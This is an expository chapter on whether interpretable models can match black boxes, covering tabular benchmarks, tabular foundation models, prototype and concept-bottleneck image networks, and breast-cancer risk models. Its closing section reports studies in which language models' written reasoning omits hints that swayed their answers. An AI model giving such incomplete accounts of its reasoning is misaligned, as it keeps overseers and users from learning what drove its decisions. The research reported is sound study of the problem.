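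Advocates of readable models can also mislead by leaving the black box untuned. On TabArena's credit card default dataset, the EBM, a readable model, has an AUC of 0.783, while a random forest with default settings reaches only 0.765. Tuning raises the forest to 0.780, which removes most of the EBM's lead, and a tuned neural network, TabM, beats the EBM with 0.788. A fair comparison therefore needs several strong black boxes as well as several kinds of readable model.

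Accuracy figures also can't show whether the rival is interpretable. The curves of an additive model become ambiguous when its inputs overlap. Suppose a bank records both missed payments and reminder letters, and sends one letter for each missed payment. For a borrower with two of each, one model might add 0.9 to the log-odds of default for the missed payments and nothing for the letters. Another might add 0.45 for the missed payments and 0.45 for the letters. A third might add 1.5 for the missed payments and subtract 0.6 for the letters, which makes reminders appear to reduce risk. All three give every borrower the same forecast, so they are equally accurate.

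Zhang and colleagues show that this also happens when the overlap is only partial. They generated data in which the outcome depended on three inputs, one of which was almost a function of a fourth. An additive model with the three true inputs had a typical error of 0.528. When they replaced the overlapping input with the fourth one, the error rose to 0.539, which is about as much as it varied from run to run (0.01). Someone reading the second model would conclude that the wrong input mattered. Their models used neural networks to fit the curves, but the same ambiguity affects any additive model, including an EBM.

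This matters to a bank that uses the curves to explain why it refused a loan. In the letters example, the main reason could be missed payments or a tie between missed payments and letters, depending on which of three equivalent models the program happened to find. Removing the letters solves the problem there. When neither input is clearly redundant, Zhang and colleagues favor showing experts several good models instead of one. Rudin considers having several good models an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. They can choose only if the analyst looks for the alternatives and shows them.

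### Going back to the data

So far the data have stayed fixed while the models changed. Rudin argues that real projects shouldn't work this way. Her main evidence is the New York manhole project, which she joined in 2007. The project's records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, old accounts of electrical cables and results from a new inspection program. They were hard to combine and full of errors.

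The algorithms performed about equally well on any fixed version of these records, and Rudin recalls that boosting and support vector machines never improved on logistic regression. A comparison of algorithms alone would have stopped there, but the engineers' objections to the logistic regression exposed false assumptions about how the records had come about, as well as faults in the database. The team corrected the data, built new inputs and refitted the models. Rudin reports that this improved performance significantly, though she gives no figure, and that the most accurate final models were small ones with meaningful inputs.

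A bank can follow the same cycle. It fits a readable model, asks loan officers which parts look wrong, and checks those parts against the files. An officer might notice that the predicted risk drops at the fifth missed payment, and the files might show that a branch entered 5 whenever the number was unknown.

The cycle can also spoil the comparison unless the bank retrains the black box after each correction. Suppose the readable model is right on 70% of loans at first and the black box on 71%. Correcting the data and retraining both models raises these figures to 76% and 76.5%. Comparing the new readable model with the old black box would show the readable model five points ahead, when it is half a point behind. The bank should also set some loans aside from the start, because each round of changes fits the model a little more closely to the loans people have examined. It can clean the set-aside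 loans by the same rules, but it should score both models on them only once, at the end.

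## What large comparisons on tabular data show

A hospital that runs a fair comparison learns the accuracy gap between readable and complex models for one task. Researchers have compared such models on dozens of tasks. The hospital can use their results to get a rough idea of what gap to expect, and has reason to recheck its work if it finds a very different one.

### Regression against machine learning in medicine

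Christodoulou, Ma, Collins and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 clinical studies in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*. Each study compared logistic regression with at least one machine-learning method, such as a random forest or a neural network. The reviewers extracted 282 comparisons of AUC and judged each one's risk of bias. A comparison could be judged likely to be biased if, for example, the study tested its models badly or gave the two types of model different inputs.

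In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero. In the other 137, where the risk of bias was higher, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 on the logit scale, which replaces the AUC with ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)). That lead is equivalent, for example, to an AUC of 0.81 for machine learning against 0.75 for logistic regression.

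Although the average difference was zero, its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, machine learning could therefore average anything from 0.71 to 0.78. Half the studies had no more than about 1,250 patients, and flexible models need more data than that to perform at their best. The reviewers also counted single decision trees as machine learning, although people can read a small tree, so their comparison of two modeling traditions is slightly different from one between readable models and black boxes.

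Later studies have often had the same faults. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models developed using supervised machine learning techniques* (Andaur Navarro, Damen, Takada and colleagues, 2021) assessed 171 analyses of clinical models and rated 87% of them at high risk of bias. It did not compare the models with regression, but if most published accuracy figures are unreliable, a hospital can't conclude much from the number of papers that report better results for machine learning.

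Logistic regression is also a weak representative of readable models, because it can't fit curved relationships. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer, Weinzierl and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Tuning them all took 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This means that an accurate model doesn't have to be a black box, but black boxes could still have won clearly on some of the datasets.

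### How TabArena keeps score

TabArena (Erickson and colleagues), which supplied the home-equity scores in the previous section, is broader. It started with 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after removing duplicates, artificial data, images converted to tables, and data not collected for prediction. It tested 16 kinds of model, including the EBM.

The benchmark has two main scores. The first is Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset is a match between every pair of models, and the lower error wins. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is

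1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings is assigned a rating of 1000 to fix the scale.

Elo ignores the size of each win, so Erickson and colleagues added a second score, called improvability. It is the percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best model for that dataset:

improvability = (model's error − lowest error) / model's error.

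The error is 1 − AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, logistic loss for outcomes with three or more categories, and root-mean-square error (a typical size of miss that gives extra weight to large ones) for numerical outcomes. On the credit-card default data, the EBM's AUC is 0.784 and the best model's is 0.788, so the errors are 0.216 and 0.212 and the improvability is 1.9%. The overall figure is the average improvability across all 51 datasets.

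| Model, tuned and combined | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| TabM (neural network) | 1552 | 6.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 7.6% |
| EBM (interpretable) | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear | 919 | 30.6% |

RealMLP leads the EBM by 277 points, so it should win on about 83% of datasets. This clear advantage is hard to reconcile with the idea that readable models are always as accurate. But replacing the linear model with an EBM closes two-thirds of the gap to RealMLP (16.2 of 24.2 percentage points). The EBM also does slightly better than the random forest, which is a black box.

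With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have almost the same Elo (1202 and 1206), but the EBM's improvability is worse (16.0% against 13.3%). The two win about equally often, but the EBM loses by larger margins.

Each "combined" entry in the table averages the predictions of several tuned versions of a model. The EBM that was only tuned has an improvability of 15.0%. Improvability is measured against the lowest error on each dataset, which belongs to whichever of several dozen entries did best on the test cases. Nobody choosing a model could have picked that winner in advance, and some of its lead is luck, so even RealMLP, the top model, has an improvability well above zero.

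### The gap depends on the problem

Results vary enormously between datasets, which the average doesn't show. The table shows six of the datasets, using the tuned and combined versions of the EBM and the linear model. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for the other two measures. The last column is calculated from the rounded scores.

| Task | Measure | Linear | EBM | Best model | EBM's improvability |
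|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 2.5% |
| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 1.9% |
| Hospital readmission | AUC | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 2.1% |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | AUC | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 | 47% |
| Health risk in pregnancy | logistic loss | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.405 | 27% |
| Noise from an airfoil | typical error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 44% |

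On the first three tasks, the EBM is nearly as accurate as the best model. For credit-card default, switching to the best model would rank about four more of every 1,000 random pairs of borrowers correctly. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the EBM has the lowest error of any single model after tuning.

On the airfoil data, the best model's typical error is little more than half the EBM's. The task is to predict how loud a wing section will be in a wind tunnel from measurements such as its angle and the speed of the air. Physics determines most of the loudness, so the data contain little of the random variation that favors simple models. Even with its two-input terms, the EBM probably misses the combined effect of three or more inputs, or a smooth curve that its small trees can only approximate in steps.

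The pregnancy data are an exception to the pattern in which predictions about people belong with the first three rows and physical measurements with the last. The dataset has 1,014 records, each with a few health measurements and one of three risk levels, and the EBM is far behind. Some of this gap may come from how confident the models are, because the logistic loss penalizes poor probabilities as well as wrong categories. Even so, a clinic that assumed health data are too noisy for a complex model to help would have been wrong here.

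### Nearly solved tasks

The 47% improvability for Polish bankruptcies is high for a different reason, which is that the EBM makes few errors. It ranks 96.4% of random pairs correctly and the best model 98.1%, a difference of 17 pairs in every 1,000. Those 17 pairs are 47% of the 36 that the EBM ranks incorrectly.

The effect becomes extreme near a perfect score. Suppose two models have AUCs of 0.997 and 0.999, and so errors of 0.003 and 0.001. The weaker model's improvability is 67%, although the two differ on only two pairs in 1,000. The credit-card models differ on twice as many pairs, but the weaker one's improvability is only 1.9%. An average over 51 datasets can therefore depend heavily on a few where every good model is almost perfect.

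This has already affected a comparison between two leading black boxes. Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares the company's model with Google's TabFM and an enhanced version, TabFM+. Both Google models have slightly better improvability than TabPFN-3.5 but lower Elo. Nearly all of TabFM+'s advantage in improvability comes from two datasets, the Polish bankruptcies and one about contaminants in hazelnut spread, where AUCs exceed 0.997.

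A small difference between two accurate models can still matter. If a bankruptcy model ranks 36 pairs in 1,000 wrongly and a rival ranks 19 wrongly, a lender that makes many large loans may want the rival. Improvability is useful to such a lender because it measures the share of mistakes that could be avoided. It is misleading only when read as the number of avoidable mistakes.

### Models that predict in one pass

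TabPFN and TabFM are tabular foundation models. An ordinary model learns its formula from the bank's past loans. A foundation model arrives already trained and uses the past loans as reference material when it makes a forecast. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the design, which works roughly like this for a loan:

1. Before any bank is involved, the company trains a large neural network on artificial datasets that a program generates. The network practices predicting missing outcomes from the other rows.
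2. The bank gives the network its past loans, with their outcomes, and the details of a new applicant. The network's internal numbers stay as they are.
3. The network summarizes each column of the table and then condenses each row into a list of numbers of fixed length.
4. It compares the applicant's list with those of past borrowers and gives each borrower a weight. The forecast is the weighted share of borrowers who defaulted.

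If there were only three past borrowers, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third had defaulted, the forecast chance of default would be 0.5 + 0.2, or 70%. In practice there may be thousands of borrowers, and TabPFN-3.5 combines the results from eight rearranged copies of the table. Adding up the weights is simple, but they come from a network with 220 million parameters, which makes the model a complete black box.

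These models have raised the performance that black boxes can reach on tabular data. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has an Elo of 1866 on TabArena, compared with 1404 for tuned and ensembled LightGBM, the best of the boosted-tree methods. That gap implies that TabPFN-3.5 would win about 93% of head-to-head comparisons with LightGBM. Its improvability, the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce its error, is 7.0%, against 16.4% for LightGBM. TabPFN-3.5 needs no tuning, so a bank without specialists could run it in an afternoon.

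The technical report's tables leave out the EBM, so they don't show how far readable models now trail. Subtracting the EBM's rating of 1292 on the original benchmark from 1866 wouldn't measure the gap, because ratings from different leaderboards aren't comparable. LightGBM's rating, for example, fell from 1532 to 1404 between the two leaderboards, mainly because stronger models had been added.

Improvability also rises when a new top model lowers the best error on each dataset. RealMLP's rose from 6.4% to 14.3%, which implies that the lowest errors fell by about 8% on average. If the same fall applies to the EBM, its improvability would now be about 22% (1 − 0.856 × 0.857/0.936). This is only an estimate, but the same calculation gives 16.0% for LightGBM and 16.8% for XGBoost, close to the 16.4% and 17.1% that Prior Labs reports.

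Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* page has a third-party copy of the leaderboard from June 2026 that puts both kinds of model on one scale. It lists TabPFN-3, the predecessor of TabPFN-3.5, at 1673 and the EBM at 1272. A gap of 401 points would mean that TabPFN-3 beats the EBM about 91% of the time, but many of those wins could be as small as the one on credit-card default.

Prior Labs deliberately leaves the workings of the strongest version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, out of the technical report, so the model is secret as well as complex. Anyone can download the standard model for research and internal evaluation, but a bank needs a commercial license to use the model's outputs in business decisions. The free license also rules out benchmarking to decide which product to buy, so a bank should read it before using the model as the black box in its comparison.

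### New places, later dates and large tables

All TabArena scores come from random splits, which draw the test cases from the same pool as the training cases. Erickson and colleagues excluded any task for which a random split would be unrealistic. This criterion removed 68 of the 119 datasets that met all the others, leaving 51. The benchmark therefore omits many situations in which lenders and hospitals use models.

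*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with two people who have the same transaction records. One wants to find fraud among past transactions, so a random split is fair. The other wants to block fraud as it happens, so the test cases must come later than the training cases. A random split would exaggerate the accuracy of the second person's model by letting it learn from later transactions. A hospital that buys a model developed elsewhere needs what the paper calls a grouped split, in which the test patients come from hospitals that contributed no training data.

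The BeyondArena benchmark has 142 datasets, chosen from 1,128, and includes both kinds of split and tables with up to a million training rows. The three foundation models tested on it did best on small tables with random splits. They stayed competitive on time-ordered data up to 100,000 rows, but did worse than boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on grouped data and on very large tables.

TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps. According to Prior Labs, it ranks first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned neural networks still do better on the grouped, time-ordered and large datasets. On grouped and time-ordered datasets with fewer than 100,000 rows, it matches the best of those networks. Its Thinking version beats RealMLP on 79% of the test splits in this harder benchmark, down from 96% on TabArena.

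Part of the improvement on grouped data came from a change in the inputs. BeyondArena normally removes the column that identifies the group, such as the hospital. When each row had its own outcome, Prior Labs put the column back for its own models, because rival models already benefit from the grouping when their settings are tuned. On grouped data that included large tables, this moved TabPFN-3.5 from ninth place to fourth. The argument for the change is reasonable, but the result shows that one column can change a ranking substantially.

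BeyondArena, the largest benchmark with realistic splits, includes a linear model but no EBM, so it can't show whether the EBM's disadvantage grows or shrinks when a model moves to a new hospital or a later year. If Hand is right that small gains often vanish in real use, the disadvantage should shrink, at least where the extra accuracy came from patterns peculiar to the original data. But an EBM's curves can also pick up such patterns, so a hospital would have to test both models on patients from elsewhere.

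### Keeping the gain and the readability

Several groups have tried to build models that are as accurate as foundation models but that people can inspect. One approach, KernelICL, starts from the fact that foundation models already do something much like comparing a new case with past ones. It makes the last step an explicit weighted average of the training outcomes, so a user can see which cases produced a forecast and how much each one counted.

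How much this helps depends on the weights. If ten past borrowers carry 90% of the weight, a loan officer can pull their files and judge whether they resemble the applicant. Reading individual files won't help if the weight is spread over 5,000 borrowers. In either case, a neural network determines what counts as similar in a way the officer can't follow. A list of similar borrowers also wouldn't provide the reasons that Regulation B requires.

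Another approach is distillation, which trains a GAM to imitate a foundation model. A bank could use TabPFN to generate forecasts for 100,000 invented applicants and fit a GAM to those forecasts. This is appealing because a forecast carries more information than an outcome. The foundation model can directly estimate a borrower's risk at 20%, while the bank's records show only whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Measuring that risk from outcomes to within a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,600 such borrowers.

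Distillation can therefore help a GAM that does badly because it has too few records, but not one that has the wrong form, since a sum of curves can't copy an interaction for which it has no term. The distilled GAM will also copy the foundation model's mistakes, so the bank should compare it with a GAM trained on the real outcomes. The bank also needs the commercial license, because the free license's restrictions extend to models derived from TabPFN.

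A bivariate additive model adds up terms that each use at most two inputs, and it can include many more pairs than an EBM usually does. With five inputs, as in the airfoil data, there are only ten pairs, and an engineer could study all ten charts. The number rises to 435 with 30 inputs, which is too many charts to read in practice. The method therefore suits problems with few inputs, or banks willing to limit the number of pairs and accept some loss of accuracy.

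None of these methods removes the trade-off entirely. KernelICL still relies on a network that nobody can follow, and the two additive approaches cannot capture effects that depend on three or more inputs at once. But these methods give a bank more kinds of model to try before it decides that its search has failed.

### How far "no trade-off" survives

Counting the tasks on which a readable model matches the best one is more informative than averaging scores across tasks. On 19 of 29 TabArena datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the rounded AUC of the explainable boosting machine (EBM) is no more than 0.01 below that of the best single model. On one of the other ten, predicting who will give blood, logistic regression reaches 0.755 against a best score of 0.756. Someone who tried both readable models would therefore come this close to the best model on 20 of the 29 tasks, or 69%.

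The EBM trails by less than 0.02 on seven of the ten failures. The other three, where the gap is 0.04 or more, involve predicting whether an employee should have access to a company resource, whether a driver will accept a coupon, and whether a piece of software has defects.

Predicting a quantity is harder for readable models. On seven of 12 TabArena datasets with numerical outcomes, including both datasets of house prices, switching from the EBM to the best single model would cut error by more than 10%. On the other five, it would cut error by less than 6%.

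These counts contradict Rudin and Carlson's claim that an accurate and interpretable model can "pretty much always" be found, if "accurate" means within 0.01 of the best. They equally contradict DARPA's view that accuracy and interpretability are inherently in tension. For a yes-or-no prediction from a table, a bank could reasonably start by assuming a 70% chance that an equally accurate readable model exists, then adjust that figure based on how its own algorithms compare. The true chance may be higher, because the count covers only two kinds of readable model and a specialist might build a better one.

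It may also be lower, because the count uses the black-box models of 2025. On the Polish bankruptcy data, the best AUC has since risen from 0.981 to over 0.997, which widens the EBM's gap from 0.017 to more than 0.03. Such a high score might also mean that the records contain a trace of the outcome. On noisier tasks like credit-card default, newer models have less room to improve, and the gap is likely to stay small. To find out which case applies, a lender can train a current foundation model and an EBM on its own loans from earlier years and test both on the latest year's loans.

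## Images, text and other cases where a rival is hard to build

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) came close to the best black box on most yes-or-no tasks, but the data for those tasks were tables of meaningful inputs such as age and income, unlike mammograms or doctors' letters. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but argues that designers can build some of it into image models without losing accuracy.

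### Why pixels and words make poor inputs

A short formula is a sensible goal for a table of data but not for a photograph, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A small color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A point score could add 2 points whenever pixel 4,017 is bright, but that pixel may show a bird's wing in one photo and sky in the next. Moving the camera slightly changes most of the numbers, even though the bird is the same. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image model interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

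A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, but that meaning depends on the words around it. If a score adds a point whenever "cancer" appears, "no sign of cancer" and "clear signs of cancer" get the same point. Counting words can still be enough for simple sorting, such as filtering spam.

A hospital could ask radiologists to record a few findings from each image and combine them into a point score. People could follow how the findings lead to the score, but a radiologist would have to read every image, and the score would miss anything the radiologist didn't record. Researchers have therefore tried to build neural networks that people can at least partly follow.

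### "This looks like that"

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it works like this:

1. An ordinary image network divides the photo into a 7-by-7 grid and describes each square with a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. ProtoPNet compares the squares with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of one training photo, such as a particular woodpecker's head.
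3. For each prototype, it finds the closest square and converts the squared distance d into a similarity score, roughly the natural logarithm of (d + 1)/d. If d is 0.02, the score is 3.9, and if d is 0.3, the score is 1.5.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

On a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against that species' prototype head, and the wing scored 4.4 against the prototype wing. A user can compare the matched patches and check the addition, but the numbers in step 1 come from a neural network that nobody can follow.

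The table compares the accuracy of six image networks with and without prototypes, on photos cropped to the bird.

| Underlying network | Ordinary version | With prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

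Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the other four. The best ordinary network was 82.3% accurate and the best ProtoPNet 80.2%, a difference of 21 errors per 1,000 photos. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but it gives the user 6,000 prototypes to consider, and combining ordinary networks would probably make them more accurate too. On uncropped photos, a combined ProtoPNet reached 80.8%, while the most accurate network that Chen and colleagues list reached 86.5%.

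Later prototype networks still don't have competitive predictive performance, according to *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers. For this family of networks, that contradicts the claim by Rudin and colleagues that interpretable image networks lose no accuracy. The survey also found that different training runs produce different prototypes. Only two of the papers dealt with text. Most of the image networks take in pictures about 224 pixels wide, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels.

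### Likeness that people don't see

A prototype explains a prediction only if patches the network treats as similar also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this in two ways in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They first altered bird photos with noise too faint for people to notice. ProtoPNet still named the right species, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. Somebody would have to craft such noise deliberately, so their second test matters more to a hospital.

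In that test, the researchers compressed the training photos of half the species, which left faint marks in them. They then showed the network the same test photos with and without compression. The similarity scores fell sharply when the marks were missing, so the network had been relying on them, but its explanations didn't show this. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its cancer images came from one type of scanner.

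The highlighted patches can also mislead. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) points out that such networks use the entire image to compute the numbers for each square, so a match that appears on the bird's head may depend partly on the background. The paper proposes a design that restricts each match to the part it shows.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people spot errors, using nearly 1,000 participants, two prototype networks and two heat-map methods. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When asked to pick the correct prediction from four shown with explanations, they succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For one of the prototype networks, their similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the network's own (0.06). Even so,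 they preferred a model with explanations unless the one without was about 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the networks' similarity scores and asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. These faults may have made prototypes look worse than they are, but they don't affect the compression test, which didn't rely on participants' ratings. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reported prototypes that resemble the new image about 17% more closely than those of the best earlier method. Software measured the resemblance, so it is still unclear whether people would see it.

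### Naming the steps in between

A concept bottleneck model avoids the problem of unnamed likenesses by predicting findings that already have names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this method to grade arthritis from knee X-rays:

1. Radiologists label the training X-rays with ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.
2. A neural network learns to predict these findings from the image.
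3. A second model predicts the grade from the ten predicted findings alone.

If the network mistakes a smudge for a bone spur, a doctor can correct that finding and get a new grade. The second model in this study was a small neural network, but a hospital could use a point score instead.

In grading arthritis on a four-level scale, the bottleneck model had a typical error of 0.418, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 0.441. On the 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model, which used 112 attributes such as wing color, was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The bottleneck model probably did relatively better on arthritis because radiologists use the same ten findings to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little, while a list of attributes may miss much of what distinguishes 200 species.

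The 19.9% error came from training both parts together, which lets the network adjust its concepts to improve the final answer. Training them one after the other or separately raised the error to about 24%.

### Hidden information in the concepts

Training the parts together also lets the network pass on information that the user can't see, because it gives each concept a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose it gives "black wings" 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for other black-winged birds. A user would read both as "yes", but the second model can use the difference to recognize a crow.

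*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could harm patients. In its example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its tumor-grade score. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

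Passing on only yes-or-no values and training the two parts separately prevents this, but lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists are usually incomplete, so accurate models often need some hidden information. He also argues that the right training can keep users' corrections working. This is a good defense of these models as tools, but a model that needs hidden information to be accurate can't show users everything its predictions depend on. Such a model still trades some interpretability for accuracy, which it was designed to avoid.

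A hospital can check a network's concept values for hidden information, or leakage, with a method from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). The method ranks the concepts by how closely their true values track the outcome, from least to most. It then tries to predict the outcome from the first few concepts, adding more from the list each time, and compares predictions made with the true values to those made with the network's. If the network's values predict better, they contain something besides the concepts. Passing such a check isn't enough to show that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, and one scored almost zero only because it predicted the answer from the image instead.

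### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mirai is a neural network that uses a screening mammogram to estimate a patient's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) found in *AsymMirai* that it depends heavily on differences between the two breasts. When they replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even for patients with lesions that needed attention.

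They used this finding to build a simpler model, AsymMirai:

1. Mirai's own first stage converts the four standard images, two of each breast, into grids of numbers.
2. AsymMirai compares the left and right breasts at each location.
3. In each of the two views, it finds the window with the largest difference. The window covers 1/25 of the image.
4. It averages the two differences to get a single risk score.

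Mirai instead feeds the numbers from the first stage into a second complex network. The study included 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, but the AUCs come from a validation group of 16,314 patients, 236 of whom developed cancer. Only 5,419 had enough follow-up for the five-year figure.

| Years ahead | Mirai's AUC | AsymMirai's AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
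| 3 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The paired test shows a clear difference between the two models at every horizon (P = 0.002 or less). Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but the paired test is the better guide because both models scored the same patients. With an AUC gap of 0.05, AsymMirai puts about 50 more of every 1,000 random pairs of patients in the wrong order, and it would fail the 0.01 margin applied earlier to tabular data. The gap almost disappeared for patients under 50, whose five-year AUCs were 0.66 and 0.65.

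AsymMirai is less accurate, but it shows radiologists where it found the largest difference. If the window lies on an implant or a badly positioned image, they can discount the score. In one example, poor positioning led AsymMirai to rate a 73-year-old who did not develop cancer as high risk. Mirai also placed her in the 84th percentile of risk, but it gave only a score, with no way to see why. Radiologists still can't tell what kind of difference AsymMirai found, because it uses Mirai's first stage, which is a black box.

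AsymMirai also inherits from that stage a tendency to predict less accurately for African American patients. Its three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for white patients, while Mirai's were 0.69 and 0.77. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap between the groups to Mirai's training data, of which only 3.75% came from African American patients.

The study reports a three-year AUC of 0.92 for patients whose window stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next, but this figure covers only 183 patients, from a group of 549 in which five developed cancer. It isn't comparable with Mirai's 0.72, which covers everyone with enough follow-up.

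Mirai's accuracy depends on which patients it is tested on. Its five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71 when Donnelly and colleagues excluded diagnostic mammograms, a drop as large as the gap between the two models. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a concordance index (a measure similar to AUC that takes timing into account) of only 0.63 among Mexican women. Models that ignore the image may do even worse. In a large study described in *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a traditional clinical risk model.

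### Readable language models

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues applied the bottleneck method to them in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). To sort reviews, for example, a model scores each one on named concepts such as "slow service" and makes its prediction from those scores. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary models and sometimes higher. To write new text, the model also needed a second channel without named concepts, so part of its calculation remained hidden.

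In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with most of their internal connections set to zero. The researchers could then trace, for example, how a model chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text in computer code. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

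In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model that makes its predictions largely through a layer of concepts. The company says it is about 90% as capable as existing models. But at 8 billion parameters, it is far smaller than the leading models and still too large for anyone to work through its calculation by hand.

Requiring a readable model therefore reduces performance only a little when the task is to sort short texts, and much more when the model has to write or reason. So a bank that wants to use applicants' letters can have a language model extract a few named facts, such as a recent job loss, and put them into a point score. A loan officer can then check each fact against the letter.

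### A diagnosis system without a rival

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses language models to diagnose patients. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

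No interpretable model was included, and it is hard to see what one would look like. A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep could have over a million end points, and many of these cases depend on details that no standard form would include.

The study shows that the black box is far better than generalist physicians at diagnosing cases of this kind. If the hospital's only alternative is a generalist and the results carried over, rejecting the system would mean 47 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 very hard cases. The emergency cases also show that the system does not excel only on rare conditions.

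But the study didn't measure an accuracy gap between a black box and an interpretable rival, so it can't show that a system has to be opaque to do this well. It also compared the system with physicians working without it, whereas a hospital would probably have physicians use it. Very hard cases would often go to specialists rather than generalists. A simulation also supplies findings that somebody in a clinic would have to notice by examining the patient. It would take a trial to find out whether patients would live longer or recover faster.

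The default of preferring interpretable models is little help to a hospital here. A search for an equally accurate interpretable model currently has almost no chance of succeeding, so the decision depends on how well the hospital can test the black box.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A doctor can read this text, and unlike a post hoc explanation, it can influence the answer. But the model also performs billions of calculations for every word, and these can use information that never appears in the text.

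Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Similarly, an applicant's name could sway a model that assesses loans, even if its written reasoning mentions only debts.

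The evaluation group METR got a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It used hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and the written reasoning almost always revealed the hint. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when a model can't reach the answer without it. Such cases may be getting rarer, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

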